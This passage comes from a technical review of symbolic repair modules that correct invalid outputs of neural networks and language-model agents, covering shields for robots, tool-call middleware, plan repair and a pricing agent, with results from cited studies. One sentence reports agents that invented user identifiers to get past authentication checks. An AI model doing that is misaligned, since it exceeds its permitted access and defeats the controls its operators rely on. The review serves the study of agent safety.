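That guarantee fills part of the gap in Ligatti and colleagues' theory, whose transparency principle protects only behaviour that was already valid. Leino and colleagues also call their requirement transparency, but theirs covers invalid outputs too. The layer must keep the network's top answer whenever at least one permitted ordering puts it first. So if the rules always permit the correct answer to come first, the layer never turns a correct top answer into a wrong one.

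The layer must sometimes replace the network's top-ranked answer. For example, one ACAS Xu rule permits only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in certain situations, so the layer must choose one of those even if the network ranks "strong right" first. If the rules contradict each other for some input, the layer returns no answer, so the designer still needs to provide a fallback action.

Leino and colleagues compared their layer with ART, a training method that penalises rule violations. They also used a second task, in which a network predicts whether two vehicles will collide.

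| Measure | Original networks | ART | SC-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks that obey their rules | 9 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Accuracy on the 36 faulty ACAS Xu networks | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Collision rules guaranteed | 328 of 500 | 481 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Accuracy on collision prediction | 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

The accuracy figures show that the layer doesn't interfere unnecessarily, but they provide no evidence about the quality of its answer when it has to overrule the network. None of the test cases required the layer to change the top answer, and in the collision task none broke a rule. The original ACAS Xu training data isn't public, so the test labels came from the original networks, which therefore scored 100% automatically.

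The layer had much more to correct in a test on photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 object classes in 20 families. The rule required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same family, and the original network broke it on about 98% of inputs. The layer corrected every violation without any loss of accuracy, although this rule never requires the top answer to change.

The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input for ACAS Xu and 0.82 milliseconds for an image network with about 24 million parameters. With the layer, prediction took about six times as long on the image network and about twelve times as long on a smaller one. But the added time depends on the rules and the number of labels, so it barely grows with the network's size. In the worst case, complicated rules could make the search for a consistent ordering very slow, though this didn't happen with the randomly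 generated rules that Leino and colleagues tried.

The alternative is to repair the network itself. In *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) divide the input space into regions and look for those where a verifier cannot confirm that the network follows the rule. They build a modified copy of the network for each such region and add a gate that sends the region's inputs to that copy. This succeeded on 98.46% of their ACAS Xu repair tasks and took 6.5 minutes on average. The repair happens before deployment, but unlike the SC-Net layer, the method can fail to find one.

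### Blanking the suspect symbols

SC-Nets handle a single decision with a few labels. A completed Sudoku grid has 81 symbols that constrain one another, so the system must also work out which are wrong. Earlier abductive-learning systems tried combinations of positions and used a symbolic solver to check whether changing the symbols there could produce a valid result. A Sudoku grid has 2⁸¹ such combinations.

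*Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduces ABL-Refl, a method that trains the network to flag its own likely errors. A second output layer produces a reflection vector, a list with a 1 for each suspect symbol and a 0 for every other symbol. The system blanks the symbols marked 1 and keeps the rest, then calls the solver once to fill the blanks using the rules in the knowledge base.

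In the handwritten sum, a reflection vector of (0, 0, 1) turns 3 + 5 = 9 into 3 + 5 = _, and the solver fills in 8. A vector of (0, 1, 0) leaves 3 + _ = 9, and the solver fills in 6. Choosing between the three tied repairs now means choosing which digit to blank. If the vector marks the wrong digit, the result is a valid sum that doesn't match the images. If it marks nothing, the solver receives 3 + 5 = 9 and can't return a solution. If it marks both of the first two digits, ten completions are valid and the rules don't determine which one to choose.

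The reflection layer learns without labelled examples of errors. During training, the system scores how well the output fits the rules before and after blanking, and rewards the network for the improvement. For Sudoku, a grid earns one point for each row, column and 3 × 3 box without duplicates, and ten more if the whole grid is consistent. The network could remove contradictions by blanking everything, so the system penalises it for keeping less than a chosen share of its symbols, normally 80%.

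Hu and colleagues tested ABL-Refl on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles given as digits. It solved 97.4% of them, while the same kind of network without repair solved 55.6%. The best of three other neural and neuro-symbolic methods solved 76.5%. But a symbolic solver alone solved every puzzle, taking 0.227 seconds for the whole test. ABL-Refl took 0.217 seconds, a difference well within the variation between runs. With a slower solver, ABL-Refl cut the time from 106 seconds to 32. If a fast solver is available, there is little reason to use a network for puzzles that already come as clean digits.

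The case for repair is much stronger when the input is a set of images. Hu and colleagues replaced each cell with a handwritten digit, using 0 for an empty cell. A plain solver then depends on a network to read the images and cannot correct the network's mistakes. If errors are independent, even a network that reads 99.6% of images correctly would read all 81 correctly on only about 72% of boards. Such a network combined with a solver completed 67.8% of boards correctly, compared with 77.8% for ABL-Refl, or 93.5% when ABL-Refl's image-reading network had been trained in advance.

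The method also works outside logic puzzles. Hu and colleagues used it to search a network for the largest group of nodes that all connect to one another, a problem that becomes very hard as networks grow. On four datasets, the groups it found averaged 97.9% to 99.1% of the maximum size, compared with 85.2% to 96.1% for the best competing method on each dataset.

The repair depends on marking the right symbols. Hu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which symbols to blank in the image version of Sudoku, using the same solver each time.

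| How the system chooses the symbols to blank | Errors caught | Boards correct |
|---|---|---|
| The 20% in which the network is least confident | 82.6% | 64.3% |
| NASR, a separately trained error detector | 95.9% | 82.7% |
| ABL-Refl | 99.0% | 93.5% |

The older approach of trying combinations of positions had not finished after an hour.

A single wrong digit left on the board can make the rest of the puzzle unsolvable, so the solver returns nothing. Hu and colleagues found that this happened often when they relied on confidence. Blanking a correct digit usually does less harm, since the solver can often work it out again from the others. Blanking more symbols tends to improve accuracy but gives the solver more to do. When Hu and colleagues lowered the target share of retained symbols from 90% to 70%, accuracy on the digit version rose from 96.6% to 99.1%, and the time with the slower solver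 rose from 20 to 69 seconds.

Confidence settled the handwritten sum because the module used it to compare complete readings that already satisfied the rules. Blanking the least confident symbols did badly here because this method picks the symbols to blank before it applies the rules. In one grid that Hu and colleagues examined, the network was wrong about a cell in the third row but had low confidence in a correct 7 in the top left corner. The two values often appeared together in the training puzzles, so the network had probably learned an association unrelated to Sudoku.

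Later work on abductive learning has concentrated on cases with several valid repairs. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* introduces the rules in stages, so that the system has fewer readings to choose from early in training. In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (2026) studied what happens when a system trains on the labels it has repaired. They define "legal evidence" as the total probability that the network assigns to readings that obey the rules. They analyzed a simplified model where any two valid readings differ in at least two labels. They proved that once legal evidence exceeds one half in this model, training settles on the current reading, whether or not it is true, as long as the size of each update stays within certain limits. In their experiments, the standard training algorithms SGD and Adam settled on different readings of the same data.

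### Form, value and sequence

Language-model agents usually act through tool calls, structured messages that name a function and supply its arguments. Suppose the online shop's agent is refunding a customer. If the call contains malformed JSON (the text format many tools expect) or a date in the wrong format, it needs a repair of form. If the refund exceeds what the customer paid, the call needs a repair of value. If the agent issues the refund before looking up the order, the plan needs a repair of sequence.

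These categories can overlap. If a tool requires dates as YYYY-MM-DD and the agent writes 03/04/2026, the module may rewrite the date as 2026-04-03. If the agent meant 4 March, this repair changes the value as well as the form.

*Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Airbnb that generates repairs of form automatically. Its optimiser, PRISM, groups an agent's failures by cause and fixes each group by changing either the prompt or the middleware, the code that sits between the model and its tools. The middleware can rewrite malformed arguments before execution without telling the model, return an error so that the model tries again, or block a call until a required earlier step has taken place. Only the rewriting is repair in the sense used here.

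Zhao and colleagues tested PRISM on a function-calling benchmark and on simulated customer service for a retailer. The retail agent had to succeed in all four attempts at a task.

| PRISM version | Gain on function calling | Gain on retail service |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt changes only | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Prompt and restricted middleware | 14.2 points | 14.9 points |
| Prompt and unrestricted middleware | 6.5 points | 4.7 points |

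Middleware helped most when PRISM was limited to three kinds of edit. Zhao and colleagues warn that unrestricted edits can change the meaning of a tool call. Their results combine repair with retries and blocking, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from rewriting arguments.

A simpler system in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) checks each call against the tool's schema, which lists the required fields and their permitted types. It first tries predefined edits that take little compute, such as deleting an unexpected field, and uses a language model only if these fail. It then rechecks every corrected call against the schema. Deleting a field can discard important information if the original call put it under the wrong name.

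Tool calls can also be damaged after the model has written them correctly. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) traces cases in which the software that launches a command removed quotation marks or cut off everything after the first line break. Its repair tool, Intact, chooses a fix according to where the damage occurs. Adding new quotation marks to every argument repaired only 3 of 30 deliberately introduced faults. Intact reduced the number of altered calls from 143 to zero in one coding agent and from 41 to zero in another. In the second agent, it also refused 54 calls that it could not deliver unchanged, and the model received a message explaining what had not run and why.

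Repairs to values can do more harm, because they change what the agent requests. A module can use projection to cut a $500 refund to the $200 that the customer paid, because amounts have an order, but recipients have no such order. Many account numbers include a check digit, which makes a number with one mistyped digit invalid. Changing almost any single digit could make it valid again, but most of the resulting accounts would belong to strangers. As with 3 + 5 = 9, the module has to choose among several valid corrections, and it often has only the text of the call, without the model's confidence in each digit.

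The legged robot of Rodríguez and Sánchez is an example of value repair. The translation model's commands were always well formed, so the shield corrected their content, mainly speed and gait. One rule limits speed to level 3 out of 15 on slippery ground, and another forbids galloping on steep slopes. Other rules require a later action, such as slowing to level 5 or below at some point after exceeding level 10.

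Rodríguez and Sánchez write these rules in a temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "eventually". Before the robot starts, their software treats the rules as a game against an environment that may change the terrain or slope at the worst possible moment. Solving the game produces a table of states and transitions, which the shield uses at each step to check the proposed command against its current state and the sensor readings. A safe command passes through unchanged, and a precomputed function replaces an unsafe one with a command that obeys the rules. Rodríguez and Sánchez aim to preserve the purpose of the model's command where possible, but the function is formally required only to return a valid command, not one close to the original.

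The evaluation covered 120 simulated scenarios on each of four robot types, with 1,000 steps per scenario. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the commands and 560 times when a language model planned them. With the shield, there were no violations in either case. The shield took about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available per step.

The shield made the robots safer but slower. In the separate test with nonsensical commands, it changed about 7% of the commands, and average speed fell by about a third, from 10.95 to 7.08. That drop is large for so few corrections, possibly because a robot takes time to regain speed after each one.

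Rodríguez and Sánchez also measured the effect of giving the planning model explanations of the corrections. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, repeated unsafe proposals fell from an average of 42 to 17. The model continued to make unsafe proposals, so the shield was still needed.

Sequence repairs fix plans that have steps in the wrong order or are missing a step, even if each step is reasonable. Suppose a household robot plans to find a potato and pick it up, but the potato is in a closed fridge. Inserting "open the fridge" before "pick up the potato" repairs the plan. Deleting "pick up the potato" would also remove the violation, but the robot would return without the potato. A plan's specification therefore needs to include the goal as well as the conditions for each step.

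Symbolic planning systems often have such a specification. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) includes five repair routines that don't use a language model. Four of them swap an action's arguments, reorder steps, remove redundant steps, or cut off a plan once it has reached the goal. The fifth fills a gap by giving a conventional planner, Fast Downward, the state before the gap and the state it needs to reach. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) uses similar edits to measure how wrong a plan is, counting the removals, reorderings and additions that separate it from a correct reference plan. This requires already knowing a correct plan.

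Other systems use symbolic rules to locate the fault and a language model to fix it. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated household robots. Its checker is about 250 lines of code and tracks a few facts, such as what the robot has found, what it is holding and what is open. The checker goes through the plan step by step until it finds an action whose conditions aren't met, then reports why. The language model rewrites only the remaining steps of the current sub-goal, leaving finished work and later sub-goals unchanged. *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) divides the work similarly, with a symbolic critic that identifies faults such as a condition that no earlier action satisfies.

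Strictly speaking, this regenerates part of the plan, because the language model chooses the new steps, so it doesn't carry the guarantee that a symbolic repair would. When SAGE replans after a failure, it checks the new steps once and allows one rewrite if they fail, but it doesn't check that rewrite. In simulation, failures caused by unmet conditions fell from 4.5% with a planner that wrote its whole plan at once to 0.27% with SAGE.

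Rewriting only part of the plan reduced the number of language-model calls needed to recover from a failure. Bui and colleagues introduced one failure into each task and found that SAGE needed an average of 1.18 calls to recover. Methods that rewrote the whole plan needed between 2.87 and 3.71, and all of them recovered every time. However, SAGE's initial planning used about seven times as many tokens as the one-shot planner.

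The effect on whether the robot completed its task is less certain. Two people, one of them an author, judged 72 results without knowing which method produced them, and rated 53% of SAGE's as successful, compared with 40% for the one-shot planner. But this comparison involves the whole system, including its memory of earlier plans. On a separate benchmark, VirtualHome, Bui and colleagues switched off only the checker. With the checker on, plans were shorter and, for the smaller models, easier to execute, but no more likely to be correct.

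## What must be in place before a repair can be trusted?

All the repairs described so far relied on information that someone had supplied in advance, such as the shop's advertising cap, the rules of arithmetic, or the fact that a robot must open a fridge before taking something out of it. If that information is wrong, a repair module can turn a good action into a bad one, and the result will still pass the validator. A trustworthy repair needs five things:

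- a specification precise enough for a program to check
- a correct reading of the current state
- at least one safe action in every state the system reaches
- enough time to find that action
- a model of consequences that covers how the real system behaves

### Rules a program can check

A repair module can't calculate a valid price from a rule such as "don't raise prices too quickly". "No more than 50% a week" is much better, but a programmer could still code it incorrectly, for example as a 50% limit on each price change. The agent could then raise an $80 product to $120 on Monday and to $180 on Tuesday. The validator would pass both changes, even though the price would have risen 125% in two days.

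*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. It concluded that translating requirements into formal rules is the main bottleneck, because a check against a mistranslated rule gives false assurance. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems to software, had the right meaning. GPT-4o scored 24.8% but produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time, so a syntax check would have missed most of its errors.

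Newer models do far better on the same kind of task. The 24.8% figure comes from the *Planetarium* benchmark (2024), which turns each translation and a reference version into graphs to test whether they describe the same planning task. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave tasks from this benchmark to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and between 93% and 98% of the first attempts had the right meaning. These tasks are fairly easy, though. The benchmark covers only three classical planning domains and assumes that the general description of each domain already exists, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out.

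Rosa and colleagues also tested problems that involve durations or numerical quantities. Between 93% and 100% of the two models' final translations passed every available check. A solver had found a valid plan for each one, and a language-model critic had compared it with the original text. But only 7% to 25% matched the reference exactly. This test is strict, and a translation that fails it may still be correct because the same task can be written in several ways, so nobody knows how many of the accepted translations were right. The critic's approval is weak evidence. In the main experiments, which used the older GPT-4.1 mini, Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13.

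Models can also produce a formal statement when they should have refused. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models 90 informally worded goals, half of which the formal description could not express. The models each handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly. The most common error was writing a formal goal for a request that had no correct translation. In a specification, this error is worse than a refusal because the output looks like a working rule.

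Some systems check the translation itself. *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives possible readings of a sentence through linguistic analysis and certifies a logical translation only if it is equivalent to one of them. If the check is inconclusive, the system abstains. This rules out many errors, but an ambiguous rule may have several acceptable readings, and the certified one may not be the one the rule's writer meant. *interwhen* (2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into checking code before deployment, and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to help verify that code. Rules such as "respond as soon as possible" remain hard to check because they have no clear threshold.

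Often there is no written rule to translate. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no rules, and another 24% gave only general goals, such as not fulfilling "anything unsafe", without defining the important terms. Only seven benchmarks, or 9%, stated rules that a program could plausibly check. A repair module for most of these tasks would have no specification to work from, though benchmarks reflect researchers' interests more than commercial practice.

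Where concrete rules exist, ordinary code can enforce most of them. Hong and colleagues went through the rules for three agents one by one.

| Agent | Rules analysed | Enforceable in code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical-records assistant | 57 | 34 |

Overall, code could enforce 74% of the rules, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The medical benchmark had no suitable rules, so Hong and colleagues generated them with language models. A hospital's real rules might give a different figure.

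The rules that code could not enforce fell into four groups: rules about tone, rules against making up information, rules requiring the agent to follow a set procedure, and rules that depended on common sense. A designer can sometimes make such a rule enforceable by changing it. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding what counts as asking takes judgment. Hong and colleagues suggest having the software block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can easily check this, but the new rule would also turn away a customer who asks for "some money back".

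Hong and colleagues then tested the enforceable rules. Without symbolic guardrails, the agents broke at least one rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. The guardrails prevented all of these violations by design. With them, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed rose from 68% to 70% for airline tasks, from 59% to 72% for car tasks and from 59% to 67% for medical records tasks, though the airline increase was too small to be statistically significant.

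These guardrails rejected invalid calls and returned an explanation, so the results support regeneration more directly than repair. Repair requires more than detecting an invalid call. A single comparison can establish that a passenger has already taken a flight and therefore can't cancel it, but not which booking, if any, the agent should cancel instead. A repair module could probably use well below 74% of the rules.

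### Reading the state correctly

A validator also needs the facts that its rules refer to, and the proposed action often doesn't contain them. The airline's original cancellation tool took only a ticket number. To check who owned the ticket, Hong and colleagues had to add the customer's ID to the call. They added similar fields to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools. But the agent fills in these fields and can get them wrong. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which agents invented user identifiers that got them past authentication checks. Taking the ID from the customer's login session would be safer.

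When the facts are wrong, repair can do damage that rejection would not. Suppose a product sells for $130 and its unit cost has just fallen from $125 to $50, but the shop's module still has the old cost. The agent sensibly proposes cutting the price to $90. The module calculates that this is below cost and raises the proposed price to $125. Rejection would have left the price at $130, which is also too high, but the shop had already chosen that price.

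For an agent that works from camera images, the facts themselves are uncertain. Turning raw observations into the facts that rules refer to is called symbol grounding, and many systems assume that someone has already programmed it. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) describes a system called NSAM that learns it. In one test, a version of Sudoku, the agent sees a picture of a board with handwritten digits and fills in one cell at a time. It may write a 1 only if the row and column contain no other 1, so it has to know which digits are already there.

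NSAM describes a 5 × 5 board with 125 yes-or-no facts, such as "the top left cell contains a 1". At each move, it works as follows:

1. A neural network turns the picture into probabilities for complete descriptions of the board. A logical circuit gives zero probability to any description that breaks the known constraints, for example by putting two digits in one cell.
2. The system takes the most probable description that remains.
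3. It masks every move that this description rules out, and the agent chooses from the rest.
4. After the move, the system receives one label, which records whether the boards before and after it obeyed the constraints. Training then makes descriptions that would have predicted this result more likely.

The digits don't need labels, only the moves do. Each label indicates whether a move was allowed, and the constraints help NSAM work out what this implies about the board. In one test, Han and colleagues trained NSAM on a single forbidden move, and it reduced the probability of four related moves. A method that learned from penalties reduced only the probability of the move it had tried.

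The table shows the share of training episodes with at least one violation. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses no mask, and PLPG learns a softer mask that makes risky actions less likely.

| Picture Sudoku | PPO | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 60.0% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| 3 × 3 | 99.6% | 34.6% | 1.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 100% | 38.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

Across 16 tasks, including placing queens on a chessboard and colouring graphs, NSAM's violation rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%. Its final reward always matched or exceeded that of the six other methods. When Han and colleagues replaced the logical circuit with an ordinary neural network, performance became highly unstable.

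A repair module could use the same kind of reading, but these results don't guarantee that its repairs can be trusted. The circuit ensures that a description is consistent, but not that it is true. A network that mistakes a 5 for a 6 may still produce a legal board, just as 3 + 6 = 9 was a valid but possibly wrong reading of the handwritten sum. NSAM also learns partly by breaking rules, mostly early in training. That does no harm in Sudoku, but a car can't learn to recognise obstacles this way. Someone must also supply the correct constraints, and Han and colleagues leave unknown or incorrect ones to future work.

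### A safe action in every state

Suppose the rules and the state reading are both correct. A repair module still needs a valid action to choose, now and at every later step. Krasowski and colleagues prove that this is possible with the strict test described earlier, which approves an action only if every state that could follow is safe and has an approved action of its own. The proof is short:

1. The system starts in a safe state with at least one approved action.
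2. It takes an approved action. By the validator's test, the next state is safe and also has an approved action.
3. The system is therefore in the same position as at the start, so step 2 applies again.
4. This continues until the task ends, and every state along the way is safe. The final state only has to be safe, because no further action is necessary.

This proof by induction assumes nothing about the quality of the proposals. The learned system can propose a terrible action at every step, as long as the repair module changes it to an approved one. The proof holds whether the module uses projection or replacement.

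A car shows what happens when the validator is less strict. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

speed² / (2 × braking) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

If an obstacle is 35 m ahead and there is no room to steer around it, the car hits it at about 7 m/s even under full braking. The safe action set is empty, so a better distance measure or a faster solver wouldn't produce a valid repair.

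Suppose the car needs 40 m to stop from its current speed, and the validator checks it every half second, during which it travels 10 m. At 52 m from the obstacle, the validator can approve another half second at that speed, because the car will still have 42 m in which to stop. At 42 m, it must reject the same action, and the repair module applies the brakes, stopping the car with 2 m to spare. A validator that looked only for a collision in the next half second would approve keeping the same speed at 42 m, 32 m, 22 m and even 12 m. The approval at 42 m is the mistake, because from 32 m onwards the car cannot avoid a collision.

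In practice, the validator can rely on a known fallback instead of checking the endless chain of future states that the strict test seems to require. The terminal set serves this purpose in a predictive filter. Here the fallback is braking, so the validator only has to check that the car can still stop before the obstacle.

### Enough time to compute

The car keeps moving while the software calculates. If the module starts looking for a repair at 42 m and takes 0.2 seconds to find one, the car travels another 4 m before it starts braking. It then has 38 m left but needs 40 m to stop. A late warning from a monitor would have the same effect. The validator must therefore allow for its own delay, or the system must have the braking command ready before the calculation begins.

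Designers often do the slow work in advance, as Rodríguez and Sánchez did with their robot's shield. NSAM's logical circuit can grow exponentially with the number of facts and constraints, but the system builds it only once. Each later query takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

Computing in advance is harder for a language-model agent that plans as it goes. Dantas and colleagues describe a tool that checks workflows with up to 5,000 steps or components in under a second, but it needs the complete workflow beforehand. They report that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a large software task may take hundreds. A repair module can still check each action separately, but it may not detect that the plan is heading towards a state with no valid way out.

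### When the model of the world is wrong

The induction proof assumes that the validator accounts for every state that could follow an action. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It now needs 50 m to stop. A validator that still uses 5 m/s² lets the car continue until it is 42 m from the obstacle, and the car then hits the obstacle at 8 m/s despite braking fully.

The model doesn't have to be exact to prevent this. Krasowski and colleagues allow a model much simpler than reality, provided that its errors are on the cautious side. If the designers assume wet-road braking everywhere, the car starts braking at 52 m and stops in time, although on a dry road it brakes earlier than necessary. But a model can be too cautious. One in which a pedestrian might step out at any point would hardly let a car drive through a town.

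Another approach is to change the assumptions when they turn out to be wrong. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that revises its own specification while the system runs. In one of their examples, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

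The adaptive version responds in five steps:

1. A checker detects that an observation contradicts an assumption and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit the observation. Here it removes the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
3. A second program tests whether any controller could still obey all the rules. In this case none could.
4. The learning program weakens the rules until a controller can obey them. The pump now has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.
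5. The system builds a new shield from the revised specification and continues.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where the original assumption held, then tested them in one where it sometimes failed. The rewards are negative because they measure costs, so values closer to zero are better.

| System | Runs that obeyed the revised rules | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
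| Learned agent with a fixed shield | 0% | −747 |
| Learned agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the revised rules | 100% | −1,018 |

The adaptive shield kept most of the learned agent's advantage over a fixed controller. But the 100% comes from a test that used the revised rules, which allow the pump to stay off in high water whenever there is methane, so a run in which this happens still counts as a success.

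In a second test, based on the video game Seaquest, a submarine has to rescue divers without running out of oxygen. The original specification assumed a constant rate of oxygen use, but in the test the rate doubled partway through. The fixed shield failed in every run, while the adaptive shield never let the oxygen run out. In one logged revision, the adaptive shield also dropped the requirement to reach divers in two of the depth zones. A program therefore made a decision about the submarine's purpose during the mission, though it may well have been the right one.

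The main risk of adaptive shields is that the revised rules may not be acceptable. The proofs show only that these rules are achievable and no stricter than the old ones. In the mine, weakening the methane rule would also have removed the conflict. The system relaxed the pumping rule instead because Georgescu and colleagues judged an explosion to be the greater danger. A faulty sensor could also report methane that wasn't there, and the system might then relax the pumping rule and let the mine flood.

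The system records each change in a log that people can read afterwards. But the revision takes time, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that it could become a bottleneck with large specifications. An agent can be paused briefly if it controls a pump, but not if it is driving a car. The checker also can't detect every false assumption. One version of the mine specification assumes that methane will eventually clear for at least two steps in a row. However long the methane has lasted, it might still clear later, so the system can only issue a warning.

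### When no action obeys every rule

Rules can conflict even if each is sensible and the state reading is correct. The earlier $80 product, whose unit cost jumped to $125, is an example. Once the module has the new cost, the limit on weekly increases allows a price of at most $120, but the rule against selling below cost requires at least $125. If the module corrects one rule at a time, the final price satisfies whichever rule it applied last. Applying the rules in a bad order can cause errors even when a valid price exists.

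Designers can look for such conflicts before deployment, as the second program in the adaptive shield does. This can also expose unstated assumptions. When Georgescu and colleagues added a rule that high water must eventually go down, the program found that no controller could guarantee it, because methane might stay forever. They therefore had to add the assumption that methane eventually clears.

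Ranking the rules is one way to handle a remaining conflict. The shop charges $125 if avoiding a loss matters more than limiting price rises, or $120 at a loss if the limit matters more. The ranking has to come from someone who understands the consequences, and it is much easier to agree on before a conflict arises. Georgescu and colleagues also tested a shield without a ranking, the fixed shield in the mine experiment. It carried out the agent's own proposal whenever the rules conflicted, and it failed in every test run.

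Another option is to choose the least-bad action. For the car 35 m from the obstacle, this is full braking, which reduces the energy of the impact to an eighth of what it would be at 20 m/s. Wabersich and Zeilinger's softened planning problem works similarly. Choosing the least-bad action requires a measure of how serious each violation is. This is straightforward when only the car's impact speed matters, but much harder when the shop has to weigh a loss on each sale against the anger of customers who see the price jump.

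The system can also hand the decision to a person. In one of Hong and colleagues' symbolic guardrails, fixed code prompts the customer to confirm before a ticket is cancelled, so the language model can't skip this step. The module could refer the pricing conflict to a manager, but it would still need a safe action while it waits. Pausing sales would be better than keeping the price at $80, which would lose $45 on every sale. The car can't wait for a person to decide, because at 20 m/s it would cover the 35 m in less than two seconds.

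The system may also lack a handover to a human. Dantas and colleagues describe a pre-deployment study of 18 agent workflows in which 55% failed a rule requiring a human checkpoint.

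## How well did repair work in a language-model pricing agent?

The online shop's rules in these examples come from Chimera, Akarlar's pricing agent, where a price floor can also conflict with a limit on weekly increases. Akarlar ran the agent through a simulated year with and without the repair module, so the results cover both the shop's profits and its rule violations.

### How Chimera sets a price

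Each week, the language model GPT-4o proposes a price change and an advertising budget. The symbolic module, called the Guardian, checks the proposal, and its separate correction function repairs an invalid price in three steps:

1. It clips the change to between −40% and +50% of last week's price.
2. If the resulting price is above $150, it lowers the price to $150.
3. If the price is now below the minimum safe price, it raises the price to that minimum.

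The minimum price protects a 15% profit margin. For a product that costs $50, Akarlar gives this minimum as both $57.50 and $59, probably because "margin" has two meanings. Adding 15% to the cost gives $57.50, while making profit 15% of the price gives $58.82, which rounds to $59. The table uses $59.

| Last week's price | Proposal | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
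| $100 | 60% cut, to $40 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| $60 | 30% cut, to $42 | $42 | $42 | $59 |
| $120 | 60% rise, to $192 | $180 | $150 | $150 |

The full version of Chimera adds a causal forecaster, which predicts how each candidate action would affect profit and customers' trust in the brand. Akarlar trained it on 25,000 simulated episodes, and it retrains every ten weeks during the run. GPT-4o suggests several candidates, the Guardian checks them, and GPT-4o then uses the forecasts to choose one.

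To compare trust with money, the forecaster multiplies the predicted change in trust by a dollar value that the shop's owner sets. Suppose one candidate is expected to earn $40,000 but reduce trust by 0.05, while another is expected to earn $36,000 and raise trust by 0.01. If a full point of trust is worth $150,000, the candidates score $32,500 and $37,500, so the second wins. At $50,000 a point, they score $37,500 and $36,500, so the first wins. The Guardian does not rank permitted prices.

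### A simulated year

In Akarlar's simulator, each unit costs $50 and the shop pays $3,000 a week in overheads, so

weekly profit = (price − 50) × units sold − 3,000 − advertising

Demand falls as the price rises, varies by up to 40% with the season, and grows with trust. Trust starts at 0.7 on a scale from 0.4 to 1. It rises slowly when the price holds steady or falls, and drops when the price rises. An agent can therefore raise its profit for a while by charging more, but the loss of trust reduces later sales.

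Akarlar compared GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o with the Guardian, and the full system. Each ran for 52 weeks under three prompts. One asked for sustainable profit and brand trust, one for profit through "aggressive volume expansion", and one for profit through premium prices and higher margins.

| Prompt | Model alone | Model with Guardian | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | $1.34 million | $1.69 million | $1.89 million |
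| Volume | −$99,000 | $658,000 | $1.52 million |
| Margin | $1.62 million | $1.69 million | $1.96 million |

The model alone broke the rules 8.7% of the time under the balanced prompt, 11.5% under the margin prompt and 82.7% under the volume prompt. In both versions with the Guardian, none of the prices the shop charged broke the rules, although the model still proposed invalid ones.

The volume prompt produced the largest effect. On its own, GPT-4o cut the price to as low as $50, which covers the product's cost but not overheads or advertising. Akarlar counts 43 proposals "below cost" in the 52 weeks, but only 12 weeks without a profit. Selling below cost always loses money, so most of the 43 were probably prices above $50 that broke the margin rule.

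With the Guardian in place, the model kept proposing deep discounts, which the Guardian clipped to barely viable prices. The model received feedback each time but still favoured volume. At $59, the shop earns $9 per unit before overheads. In the balanced run, the full system mostly charged between $105 and $125, and a unit sold at $115 earns $65, about as much as seven units at $59. The repaired agent stayed profitable, averaging about $12,700 a week, but this was only 43% of the full system's profit.

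In weeks when the model's price was below the $59 minimum, the executed price was $59. A one-line program that always charged $59 would have set the same price in those weeks. The Guardian could not move the price back towards $115, because $59 already satisfied every rule.

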